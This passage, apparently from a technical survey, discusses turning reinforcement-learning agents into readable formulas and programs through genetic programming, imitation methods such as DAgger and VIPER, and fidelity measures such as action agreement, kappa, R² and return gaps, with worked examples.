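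The better-performing formulas are replacement policies, and where one of them gets more reward than the network from the same starting states, the two must act differently somewhere. If the network did exploit errors in the model, an explanation of the network should reveal that, but these formulas don't. They describe the task instead. Ten separate runs that settle on nearly the same proportions between the cart-pole's state variables are good evidence about how to balance that pole, but no evidence that the network balances it the same way.

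### Building a formula from evolved features

In 2020, researchers had more success copying networks with evolutionary feature synthesis. This method starts with the state variables and combines them at random into new features, such as the product of two variables or the sine of one. It scores each feature by how closely it tracks the target values, keeps the best ones and repeats. The final formula is a weighted sum of the surviving features. Least squares calculates the best weights directly, so evolution does not have to find them by trial and error.

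The researchers tested the method on cart-pole, mountain car, the industrial benchmark and acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip up to a given height. They ran it 30 times per task and tested each resulting formula over 100 episodes. The formulas earned far more reward than those from tree-based genetic programming, though both methods fitted the recorded data about equally well. On all four tasks, they also earned more than the networks they were fitted to imitate. One cart-pole policy, with its constants rounded to three decimals, kept the pole up for an average of 993 steps out of a possible 1,001. In mountain car, formulas that used only the original variables needed 195 steps on average, compared with 119 when they used a single evolved feature. The method took between 2.7 and 15.9 times as much computing time as tree-based genetic programming.

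The agents in these experiments chose from fixed lists of actions, so these results do not overturn the finding about continuous actions. The mountain car had three actions and the industrial benchmark had 27. For each action, the method fitted a formula to output 1 where the network had chosen that action and 0 where it had not. The copied policy then took the action whose formula gave the highest output. The industrial network used only five actions, so the copy could not use the others either.

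The higher returns are also a poor sign of fidelity. Before the main search, a genetic algorithm chose which mathematical functions the formulas could use, scoring each choice by the resulting policy's return rather than its fidelity to the network. This step raised the returns but made the formulas match the network's decisions less closely, especially on cart-pole.

### Searching for return and simplicity together

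Videau (2021), in *Découverte de Politiques Interprétables pour l’Apprentissage par Renforcement via la Programmation Génétique*, tested how well formulas perform when evolved directly for return. On most of the ten tasks, the search treated return and complexity as separate goals and favoured formulas that no other formula beat on both. He compared the formulas with publicly available, already trained networks. The table gives the average return on seven of the tasks, for formulas in tree form.

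| Task | Formula | Formula, search with MAP-Elites | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | -83.2 | not tried | -83.0 |
| Pendulum | -154.4 | not tried | -154.7 |
| Mountain car | 99.3 | not tried | 94.6 |
| Lunar lander | 287.6 | not tried | 269.3 |
| Two-legged walker | 268.9 | 281.5 | 299.4 |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 9.3 | not tried | 246.8 |
| One-legged hopper | 999.2 | 2,152.2 | 2,604.9 |

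The formulas all had complexities below 65. By the same count, Videau estimates that a network for even the easier tasks exceeds 10,000.

Videau also evolved policies as lists of instructions instead of trees. His lunar-lander policy of this kind averaged 262.4, slightly less than the network. While the craft is above the ground, the main engine's thrust is -0.37 times its height, minus its vertical speed, plus 0.1. This rule ignores the craft's orientation, so Videau could predict that a lander that had turned upside down would accelerate into the ground, and simulations confirmed it. However, the mathematics alone does not always explain how a policy works. For example, the mountain-car formula in the table relies on the safeguard that stops its calculations from overflowing. The best formula that did not rely on the safeguard scored 97.6, still more than the network.

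On the walking and hopping tasks, the search got stuck on formulas that kept the agent standing still as efficiently as possible, because almost any small change towards walking made it fall over. Videau then tried to make the formulas imitate a trained network. Fitting them to the network's recorded actions did not work. Adding the network's corrections in states that the formulas had reached did not work either, and it produced formulas too long to read. When he rewarded both imitation and return, the agent started to move, but unsteadily. Like Hein and colleagues, he suspected that the network's output was too irregular to copy.

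MAP-Elites worked better. It sorts formulas into a grid by how they behave, for example by the average angle of a walker's hips, and each formula competes only with others in its cell. An early formula that walks badly can therefore survive even if one that stands still scores higher. The hopper's return more than doubled. On smooth ground, a walker whose policy was a list of instructions scored 299.6, matching the network.

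The follow-up 2022 conference paper, *Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also reports competitive results, particularly on tasks where the reward comes late. Its policies are orders of magnitude lighter than networks. In *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024) found that evolved policies were competitive with standard reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks with continuous actions. All these results are for replacement policies.

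### Does the verdict on imitation still hold?

The pessimistic conclusion about imitation holds for the procedure that Hein and colleagues tested, which fits a formula once to the states a network visits, but not for imitation in general. Several later studies have turned neural controllers into usable formulas by changing how they collect the data, what the formula describes, or the network itself.

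*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* (2024) copied the policies of walking robots into formulas with a complexity of up to 90. The gaits were poor and unstable until the researchers let the network and its copy take turns controlling the robot during data collection. They thought many more rounds of ordinary data collection might also have worked but would have been impractical.

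*Symbolic Policy Distillation for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) challenges the older verdict most directly. It points out that earlier work mostly checked whether a copy kept the network's performance and paid much less attention to whether it stayed faithful to the network. Its method, SPID, collects data in a way designed to preserve both, then uses symbolic regression to produce the formulas. In six environments, with networks trained by five different algorithms, SPID preserved performance and fidelity better than the methods it was compared with. These results show that imitation can improve a good deal on a simple fit, but not that a short formula can match any network or that SPID's copies are close enough to explain every action.

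A formula has less to capture if it starts from something people already know. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) examines networks that decide how much of an asset to hold to offset the risk of an option, a contract whose value depends on that asset's price. The Black-Scholes model, a standard tool in finance, already gives an answer, so the researchers searched only for a correction *g* to it:

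$$\text{holding} = \text{clip}\left(\Delta^{BS} + g(m, \tau, \sigma),\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here Δ^BS is the Black-Scholes answer, *m* compares the option's agreed price with the asset's expected price, τ is the time left, σ is the volatility implied by market prices, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the formulas to earlier years and tested them on later ones. The formulas often kept the network's advantage over Black-Scholes and sometimes increased it, but they did not always beat the network.

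Some of these formulas imitate a smoothed version of the network, which is easier to fit. They therefore don't explain any quirks that the smoothing removed. The researchers traded with the original network, the smoothed policy and the formula separately, so readers can see whether performance changes when the network is smoothed or when the formula replaces the smoothed policy.

Another approach is to make the network easier to copy. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) uses the term "representation gap" for the case where no program in the chosen language can express the network's policy. It describes PROPEL, a 2019 method that trains the network to stay close to what a program can express. Dhar and colleagues trained a smoother network for a similar reason. Both methods require control over the network's training, so neither helps someone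 who has to explain an agent already in use.

Genetic programming is also no longer the only way to search for the formula. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents DeRAN, which explains agents that manage mobile networks, for instance by dividing radio capacity among groups of users. A neural network proposes one formula for each number the agent outputs and learns from how closely the formulas reproduce the agent's decisions. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation of Neural A-life* (2026) uses a transformer to turn the neural policies of simulated creatures into formulas. Evolution is used to choose the transformer's design rather than the formulas themselves.

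Researchers who only need a readable controller often skip imitating a network. *Kozax* (2025), which introduces a genetic programming library, argues that a copy depends heavily on the network's quality and may lose information, and it evolves an acrobot policy directly for reward. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) also searches directly for programs, on 14 games, and notes that imitation needs a language expressive enough to mimic the network.

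A copy can also succeed at the task while acting quite differently from the original. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) copied a network that outputs a continuous force into a decision tree, which can output only a fixed set of forces. The tree completed all 50 test runs of 1,000 steps, but where the network made fine adjustments, the tree switched rapidly back and forth between strong pushes.

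## How is the match between program and agent measured?

The decision tree that replaced a network's fine adjustments with strong pushes back and forth completed every test run, so it was an excellent copy as measured by return. It would score much worse if its forces were compared with the network's state by state. Both results are valid, because fidelity depends on the measure and on the states where it is applied. A fidelity score is hard to interpret unless the measure and the states are reported with it.

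### Matching actions

For an agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions, the usual measure is action agreement, the share of tested states in which the program and the agent choose the same action:

$$A(p) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{p(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

Here *p* is the program, π is the agent's policy, *S* is the set of tested states, and 𝟙 is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. All matches count equally, which is a problem when one action is much more common than the others.

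Suppose the maze runner goes forward in 900 of 1,000 recorded states, turns left in 50 and turns right in 50. The one-word program `forward` agrees with it 90% of the time. A more useful program matches 40 of the 50 left turns and 40 of the 50 right turns, and goes forward in the other 20 states where the agent turns. But it also turns in 90 of the 900 states where the agent goes forward, 45 times in each direction, so it agrees with the agent only 89% of the time.

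| Score | `forward` | Program that turns |
|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | 90% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.55 |
| Balanced accuracy | 33% | 83% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

The chance level is the agreement expected from a program that uses each action as often as the program being measured but ignores the state. For `forward` it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which equals the actual agreement, so kappa is 0. The other program goes forward in 83% of states and turns each way in 8.5%. Its chance level is 0.9 × 0.83 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.085, or about 0.756, and its kappa is 0.55.

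Balanced accuracy is the program's agreement with the agent, calculated separately for each of the agent's actions and then averaged. The program `forward` scores 100%, 0% and 0% on the three actions, while the other program scores 90%, 80% and 80%.

Balanced accuracy and kappa both have drawbacks. If an agent with three actions turned right only twice in the whole recording, missing one of those turns would lower balanced accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. Kappa depends on how often the agent uses each action, so its values are not really comparable between agents that differ in this. It is safer to report the match rate for each action, along with the score of a program that always picks the agent's most common action.

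Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found an extreme case of this problem in *ReShap* when they copied agents that play Atari video games. One agent, trained with a method called A2C, chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of MsPacman, and another A2C agent did so in all 278,159 recorded states of RoadRunner. A decision tree with a single endpoint matches such an agent perfectly, and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Qian and colleagues rightly treat these results as uninformative.

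### Matching whole sequences

The all-or-nothing rule of the maze study gives another score, sequence agreement. For sequences of *L* decisions, it is

$$Q_L(p) = \frac{1}{|D_L|}\sum_{\tau \in D_L}\ \prod_{(s,a) \in \tau} \mathbb{1}\{p(s) = a\}$$

where *D_L* is the set of sequences and τ is one of them. The product is 1 only if every decision matches.

The share of sequences that a program reproduces in full falls quickly as sequences get longer. If a program matches each decision with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, it reproduces a sequence of 20 decisions with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and a sequence of 80 decisions with probability 1.7%. To reproduce half of the 80-step sequences, it would have to match 99.1% of single decisions. Because the share falls with length even when the program is equally accurate at every step, a falling curve does not show that the program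 is less accurate on later decisions.

Errors are rarely independent, however. A program that makes 100 errors in 100 sequences of 20 decisions has an action agreement of 95%. If it gets five sequences completely wrong and the rest completely right, its sequence agreement is also 95%, and someone can look up those five sequences and perhaps find out what they have in common. If it makes exactly one error in every sequence, its sequence agreement is zero, and no recorded sequence has a fully correct explanation. Action agreement is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to report both scores.

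The weakness of sequence agreement is that it treats a harmless slip at the last step like a complete failure.

### Comparing numbers and probabilities

When actions are numbers, the size of the mean squared error depends on their units, so researchers often convert it to R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{s}\left(p(s) - \pi(s)\right)^2}{\sum_{s}\left(\pi(s) - \bar{a}\right)^2}$$

where *ā* is the agent's average action. A perfect copy has an R² of 1, and a program that always outputs the average action has an R² of 0. Suppose a program's mean squared error is 0.36. If the agent's pushes have a variance of 4, R² is 0.91. If the agent pushes almost steadily, with a variance of 0.4, the same error gives an R² of only 0.1.

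How high R² needs to be depends on what the copy is for. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to predict how an agent and its surroundings will behave, so that testers can find likely failures without running every test. The model's R² for the agent's actions is 0.82 in a parking task, 0.79 for a simulated humanoid and 0.64 for a small car that steers from camera images. The study separately checks whether the predicted states stay close to the real ones and whether the predicted runs end at about the right time. This fidelity is enough for the tests because the model only has to rank risky situations above less risky ones. It would be a weak basis for explaining why the car steered left at a particular moment.

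Squared error is also suitable only when the numbers measure an amount. One kind of surrogate in *ReShap* is a linear formula that predicts an action's number and rounds it. In a lunar-landing task, 0 means doing nothing, 1 means firing the left engine and 2 means firing the main engine. If the agent chooses 0 and 2 equally often in states that the formula cannot tell apart, the squared error is smallest when the formula predicts 1. The surrogate then fires the left engine, which the agent never does in those states.

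Some agents choose at random, with a probability for each action. An agent that goes forward with probability 0.51 and a program that does so with probability 0.99 have the same most likely action but will behave very differently. One way to measure this is the total variation distance, averaged over the tested states:

$$TV(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - p(a \mid s)\right|$$

With two possible actions, the total variation distance in this example is 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of π log(π/*p*). It is infinite whenever the program gives zero probability to an action that the agent sometimes takes. Total variation is more practical here because an evolved program that returns one fixed action per state would have an infinite divergence from any agent that varies its action within a state.

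Randomness in the agent's choices also limits how well a program can match its recorded actions. Suppose an agent goes forward with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3. In the same state again, the agent repeats its recorded action with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A program that always goes forward matches the record 70% of the time, and no program can do better on average.

*Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) judges a copy against how consistently the agent repeats its own recorded decisions. The agent is a language model, and the copy is a much cheaper model of another kind. Replaying the agent 20 times on each of 1,998 recorded decisions gave a balanced accuracy of about 0.94 in one experimental condition and 0.79 in another. A copy that scored 0.78 would be close to the agent's consistency in the second condition but well below it in the first. The ratio of the copy's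 score to the agent's can exceed 1, because a copy that always picks the agent's most likely action can match the record more often than the agent does.

### Comparing returns

The return gap is the difference between what the agent and the program earn on average:

$$\Delta J = J(\pi) - J(p)$$

Measuring the performance gap requires running the program in the environment in place of the agent. The result therefore depends on the states the program reaches, while the other measures can use recordings of the agent. A small gap shows that the program does the job about as well as the agent, though it may do it differently. For example, the two mirror-image routes through the maze have a gap of zero.

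Many studies instead report the ratio of the program's return to the agent's, which can mislead. A program that earns 20 points more than its agent scores 110% if the agent earns 200, but 200% if the agent earns 20. When returns are negative, as in tasks that subtract a point per step, a ratio of 200% means the program did twice as badly as the agent.

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, judged their surrogates by return alone. Their method, SILVER, calculates how much each state variable contributed to the agent's choices, finds states on the border between two actions and fits a linear formula to that border. They built surrogates for three agents on each of two tasks, cart-pole and mountain-car, and tested them over ten episodes. All three cart-pole surrogates reached the maximum return of 500, and two of the three mountain-car surrogates had higher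 returns than their agents.

A good return is thin evidence that a program matches an agent, as one of the mountain-car formulas shows. It pushes left when 0.013*x* − *v* + 0.0033 is positive, where *x* is the car's position and *v* its velocity. The direction of the push depends mostly on velocity, so the rule is nearly the same as "push the way the car is already moving". Hein and colleagues evolved the rule for return, without copying any agent. A good return would show that the formula solves mountain car, which many different policies do.

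### When agreement and return come apart

The two measures conflict most clearly in an extension of SILVER to Atari games. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) copied agents trained with three common methods, A2C, DQN and PPO. For each agent, they fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for every action and picks the action with the highest sum. They averaged action agreement over 100 episodes.

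In MsPacman, the logistic regression that copied the PPO agent chose the same action as the agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. The decision tree that copied the DQN agent in RoadRunner matched it in only 54.7% of states, yet scored higher than the agent.

Several things could produce such a result. In MsPacman, the agent can push the joystick diagonally, and in a corridor "up and left" may have the same effect as "up". Action agreement counts that as a mismatch, although the copy plays no worse for it. But 82.9% may also overstate the match. The PPO agent that Qian and colleagues later recorded in MsPacman used only four of the nine available actions, and if one of them was very common, a trivial program that always chose it could have reached high agreement. The remaining mismatches may also have come at the moments that mattered most, such as when a ghost was near.

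The surrogates themselves were another weak point. Qian and Zhao fitted them only to states on the border between pairs of actions, which gave 36 examples in MsPacman and 153 in RoadRunner. *ReShap* is the successor to this study, and it fits its surrogates to all the states that the agent visited in its recorded episodes. It gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's:

| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
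|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | -258.1% |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | -598.8% |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | -1,471.0% |

Of the original examples, the logistic regression for the PPO agent in MsPacman still loses a quarter of the return in *ReShap*, but the RoadRunner tree no longer scores higher than its DQN agent. The comparison is inexact because the agents or recordings also seem to have changed. The A2C agent in RoadRunner chose several actions in the earlier study but only one in *ReShap*.

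In the lunar-landing task also, the copy that agreed with the DQN agent more often had the lower return. The tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states but earned less than half of the agent's return. The logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned almost twice the agent's return.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary check, which is reasonable for someone who wants to use the surrogate in place of the agent. But agreement should be the main measure when the surrogate is meant to explain the agent, because a reader who relies on a surrogate with twice the agent's return will have trouble understanding why the agent lands so badly.

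Where the mismatches fall can matter more than how many there are. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the networks that control small teams of simulated drones. For teams of five, their trees matched the networks in 97.9% of states. They also proved a limit on how much more often something bad can happen under the network than under the tree:

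$$P_{\text{network}}(\text{bad}) \le P_{\text{tree}}(\text{bad}) + H\varepsilon$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in a run and ε is the share of states in which the two disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the last term is 4.2. As Farooq and Iqbal point out, this limit is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Their analysis of the trees put the probability of a collision at 0.3%. For the limit to guarantee a collision probability below 1% for the networks, the trees could differ from them in only about one state in 29,000.

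In simulation, the networks collided in 0.2% of runs, very close to the rate for the trees, but they captured all their targets in 48.2% of runs, compared with 43.8% for the trees. The trees were closer to the networks on collisions than on captures because of where the mismatches occurred. About 68% occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours in communication range, and only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone, where a wrong move could cause a crash.

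One could build this into the measure by giving more weight to states where the choice of action has large consequences:

$$A_w(p) = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{p(s) = \pi(s)\}}{\sum_s w(s)}$$

The weight *w* could be the difference in expected return between the best and worst actions in that state. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) uses a related idea to fit surrogates, concentrating on the decisions that matter most for the return. But such weights hide habits that have little effect on the return. If heading for the top-right corner usually makes no difference to the cheese-seeking agent's reward, a program that lacks this habit would score almost as well as one that has it.

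### Choosing the states

Every measure so far averages over some set of states. Recent work on explaining classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, makes the importance of that choice explicit. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines target-model fidelity as the agreement between a surrogate and the model it explains under a specified evaluation distribution. This distribution determines which inputs count and how much. When both models output probabilities, he measures their disagreement as

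$$D_\mu(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[\left(g(x) - f(x)\right)^2\right]$$

where *f* is the original model, *g* is the surrogate and μ is the evaluation distribution. The formula compares the surrogate only with the model, so a surrogate that reproduces all the model's mistakes gets a perfect score.

Burger trained a small neural network to separate two groups of points and picked 50 places where its output barely favoured either group. Around each place he scattered random points, fitted a simple surrogate to the network's output there, and tested it on fresh points scattered in the same way. The average disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.0536, but it was about twice as high, 0.1094, close to the place the surrogate was meant to explain. Only 4.3% of the test points fell that close, so they barely affected the average.

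He also compares each surrogate with a simple reference predictor *r*:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g, f)}{D_\mu(r, f)}$$

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate is no better than the reference. With a constant prediction as the reference, average skill was 0.742 over all test points but only 0.258 near the points being explained.

R² and kappa have the same form: one minus the ratio of the program's error to the error of a reference. For R², the reference is the agent's average action, and for kappa it is choosing without looking at the state. The choice of reference can change the conclusion. In the earlier maze example, the program that turns had a kappa of 0.55. With `forward` as the reference, which is wrong in 10% of states, its score is 1 − 0.11/0.10 = −0.1. A report therefore has to name the reference as well as the score.

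High overall agreement can also hide a poor match at the junctions of a maze. Suppose 95% of a maze-running agent's recorded states are in corridors and 5% are at junctions. A program that matches 99% of the agent's corridor decisions but only 40% of its junction decisions has an overall agreement of 96%. The junction figure is more useful for understanding how the agent chooses its route.

The best states for comparing the program with the agent depend on the purpose. States recorded while the agent acts show how well the program describes the agent's normal behaviour. States the program reaches when it is in control matter more if the program will replace the agent. Altered states, such as a maze with the cheese in a new place, test whether the program still matches the agent when familiar patterns no longer hold.

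Randomly generated states are often impossible. Burger added random noise to census records and found that about 73% of the results broke basic rules, mostly by containing negative capital gains or losses. Noise that preserved the correlations between the variables did no better, but resampling from similar real records produced no such violations. Filling a 5 by 5 patch at random with walls and floor would likewise create many views that no maze contains, and we would learn little about the agent from agreement on them.

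The test states should also be ones the search did not use. Consecutive states in a run are often nearly identical, so setting aside every tenth state hardly helps. Setting aside whole runs, or whole mazes, gives a much better test.

### What to report about a surrogate

"Fidelity" can refer to different measures. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word for a score given to sets of demonstration runs that show people how an agent behaves, not for whether a program chooses the same actions as the agent. A report should therefore give the formula, or at least define exactly what counts as a match, and state where the tested states came from and which policy was in control when they were recorded. *ORCAID* (2026), which describes agents with continuous actions by sets of rules, sensibly reports the squared error on test data, the ratio of returns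 and the size of the model separately.

One simple baseline is to always take the agent's most common action. For an agent that acts at random, the report should also state how often the agent repeats its own recorded choice.

Evolution can produce a different program each time, so a single good result may be luck. Results should include the spread over repeated searches and, if possible, over separately trained agents. The number of tested states also affects the uncertainty. If a program matches the agent in 95 of 100 independent states, its true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. States from the same run are not independent, which makes the uncertainty larger. Resampling whole runs instead of single states accounts for this.

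A program's size should be reported with its score, because making a program larger can raise its agreement with the agent. For the five-drone teams, trees of depth 10 matched the networks in 91.2% of states and trees of depth 15 in 97.9%, but the deeper trees had about 1,800 decision points each. The reported size must also be that of the program that was scored. *ReShap* prints trees cut to a depth of three to make them readable, but its scores come from the full trees.

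A formula is also incomplete without the units of its inputs. Another mountain-car formula from Li and colleagues pushes left only when 0.35*x* − *v* − 0.3 is positive. In the standard version of the task, *x* never exceeds 0.6 and the speed never exceeds 0.07, so this formula would always push right and the car would never get out of the valley. In their tests, the car did reach the top with this formula, so the inputs were probably rescaled.

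A few lines can report all of this, as in this invented example for the maze runner: "The program has 37 nodes. It chose the same action as the agent in 94% of 12,000 states, recorded while the agent controlled 60 runs in ten mazes not used in the search. Always going forward matches the agent in 81% of these states. At junctions, the program matched the agent in 72% of states. Ten repeated searches produced programs that scored between 88% and 95% overall."

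## Why can a program that matches the records fail when it runs?

A program can match an agent in most recorded states and still fail when it takes control. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* reports an example from a lunar-landing task, where the trained agents had a typical return of 221. Rules fitted to the agents' recorded flights crashed the lander, with returns between -467 and -240. Dividing each input into finer steps made the rules agree with the agents in more held-out states, but the lander still crashed.

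The agreement scores were accurate, but they covered only states that the agents had reached. The lander soon reached other states when the rules controlled it.

### How errors compound

Fitting a program once to an agent's recorded decisions is called behaviour cloning. A good agent's records mostly contain states in which things are going well. One wrong action can take the program to a state unlike any of these. Because the program was not fitted to such states, it will probably take another wrong action and move further from the recorded ones.

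Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this happen in the video game Super Mario Bros. They fitted a controller to the decisions of a near-optimal planner, which always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle. The planner never did, so its games did not show how to get out of that position, and recording more of them did not help.

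Suppose a program chooses the wrong action in 1% of the states the agent visits, and loses one point for each step it spends off course. The table gives the average loss if the program always recovers immediately and if it never recovers.

| Steps in the run | Recovers at once | Never recovers | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
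| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 100 |

Without recovery, going from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the loss, because a longer run has both more chances for a first error and more steps left to lose after it. The last column is the general bound for behaviour cloning. If a step can cost at most one point, a run has *T* steps and the program errs with probability ε in the agent's states, the return gap satisfies

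$$J(\pi) - J(p) \le T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross and colleagues point out that in some tasks, losses do grow with the square of the run's length. In many others, they grow more slowly. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, re-examine the common belief that losses from cloning must grow this fast. In the acrobot task, where small errors tend to correct themselves, the rules in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* did almost as well with plain cloning as with the remedy described next.

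### Collecting the agent's corrections

The remedy is to find out what the agent would do in the states that the program reaches. Ross and colleagues proposed a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Let the agent act, record its states and actions, and fit a first program to them.
2. Let the program act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent which action it would take in each of those states. These actions are only used as correct answers, so the program stays in control.
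4. Add the new states and answers to all the earlier data, and fit a new program to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the program that does best in a final test.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behaviour cloning with an interactive data-collection loop. DAgger suits surrogate programs well because a trained network can quickly supply the actions for thousands of states, whereas a human expert would soon tire.

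Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert, collecting about 1,000 decisions per lap. With plain cloning, the kart fell off the track just as often after extra laps, because the expert's laps were all alike. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

Early programs can waste a round by producing thousands of nearly identical states, such as Mario pressed against the same obstacle, so the method lets the agent take some of the actions during data collection. In Mario, halving the agent's share of control after each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the agent controlled only the first round, out of about 4,250 for a full stage.

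DAgger also has a better bound:

$$J(\pi) - J(p) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \text{a term that does not grow with } T$$

Here *u* is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. The error ε_N is the lowest average error that any single program in the chosen language can achieve over the states collected in all *N* rounds. For a run of 100 steps with ε_N at 1% and *u* at 2, the first term is only 2 points. The loss then grows in proportion to the length of the run.

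For this result to help with evolved programs, errors must be recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of a run, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of *T*. The language must also be able to express something close to the agent's policy, or ε_N stays high however many rounds there are. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, a list of nine cart-pole rules agreed with the agent in about 90% of held-out states but had a return of only about 210, against the agent's 490. With about 34 rules, the return rose to 473. On the lunar lander, DAgger replaced the crashes with a return of 155 at the finest setting, still well short of 221.

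The third condition is that the fitting method's average error over many rounds must approach that of the best single program. Ross and colleagues get this guarantee from a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped error surface with one lowest point. Decision trees and evolved programs don't have such a surface. In an evolved program, changing a single node can change the action in half of all states. DAgger can still work well with trees and evolved programs, but the proof no longer applies.

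### Weighting states by what a mistake costs

DAgger counts every wrong action equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which adds information about how much a mistake would cost. It uses the agent's action values. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and letting the agent make every later decision. VIPER gives each state the weight

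$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the expected return when the agent also chooses the first action.

In one state, the two available actions might have values of 10 and 9.9, and in another, 10 and -100. If the agent picks the better action in both, the weights are 10 - 9.9 = 0.1 and 10 - (-100) = 110, so a mistake in the second state counts 1,100 times as much. VIPER samples its training data in proportion to these weights. If the records contain 10,000 states of the first kind and ten of the second, those ten states will make up about 52% of the data.

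The weighting made the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees from an agent that plays Atari Pong, using seven numbers describing the ball and paddle as input instead of the screen image. To reach the perfect score of 21, DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes and VIPER one of 769. For a score of 20, they needed 3,459 and 127 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are still not the best possible compromise between size and performance. They also play poorly when a tree can't represent the agent well, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out.

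The weight has a weakness because it considers only the worst available action. Suppose a third action with a value of -100 is added to the first state. The weight jumps from 0.1 to 110, even if the program only ever confuses the two good actions. The cost of the action that the program actually chooses would be a better score:

$$\ell(s,p) = V(s) - Q(s,p(s))$$

Bastani and colleagues prove that the average total of this loss over the program's own runs equals the return gap. They used the cruder weight because their theory requires a convex loss. Genetic programming doesn't, so it could use the exact loss as its fitness. The result would depend on how accurate the action values are, and learned estimates may be poor in states the agent rarely visited.

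### How much correction helps, and what it costs

The largest comparison of these methods is by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. To study readability, they copied trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies. About 35,000 of these were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and 400 for Atari games with lists of objects as input instead of images.

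DAgger beat behaviour cloning on classic control and MuJoCo with the same number of recorded steps, so its advantage did not come from more data. On Atari, Kohler and colleagues tested only DAgger, with and without VIPER's weighting, and the weighted version did better. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the original network, typical scores were roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on classic control, at most about 0.33 on MuJoCo and about 0.2 on Atari.

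These averages understate how well the best copies did, because they include very small students that had little chance of copying a complex network. The students were decision trees, linear formulas and small neural networks, which standard software fits quickly and reliably. None were evolved programs, so the scores show how hard the tasks are to copy but not how well genetic programming would do on them.

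Repeated fitting takes much more time with an evolutionary search. VIPER fitted 80 trees for Pong, one after each round of data collection. The timed search in the maze study took 13.7 minutes, so 80 searches of that length would take about 18 hours. Later rounds would take longer, because each candidate has to run on all the states collected so far. Starting each round from the previous population would save time, as it did in the maze curriculum, but a population that has converged on one kind of program may adapt badly to new states. Testing candidates on only a sample of the states would also save time. Neither shortcut guarantees success, since Videau's evolved formulas never learned to walk even with a network's corrections.

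### Learning from the agent's value estimates

Many agents have a critic, a second network that estimates action values during training. Researchers have used critics to copy agents and to evolve programs that replace them.

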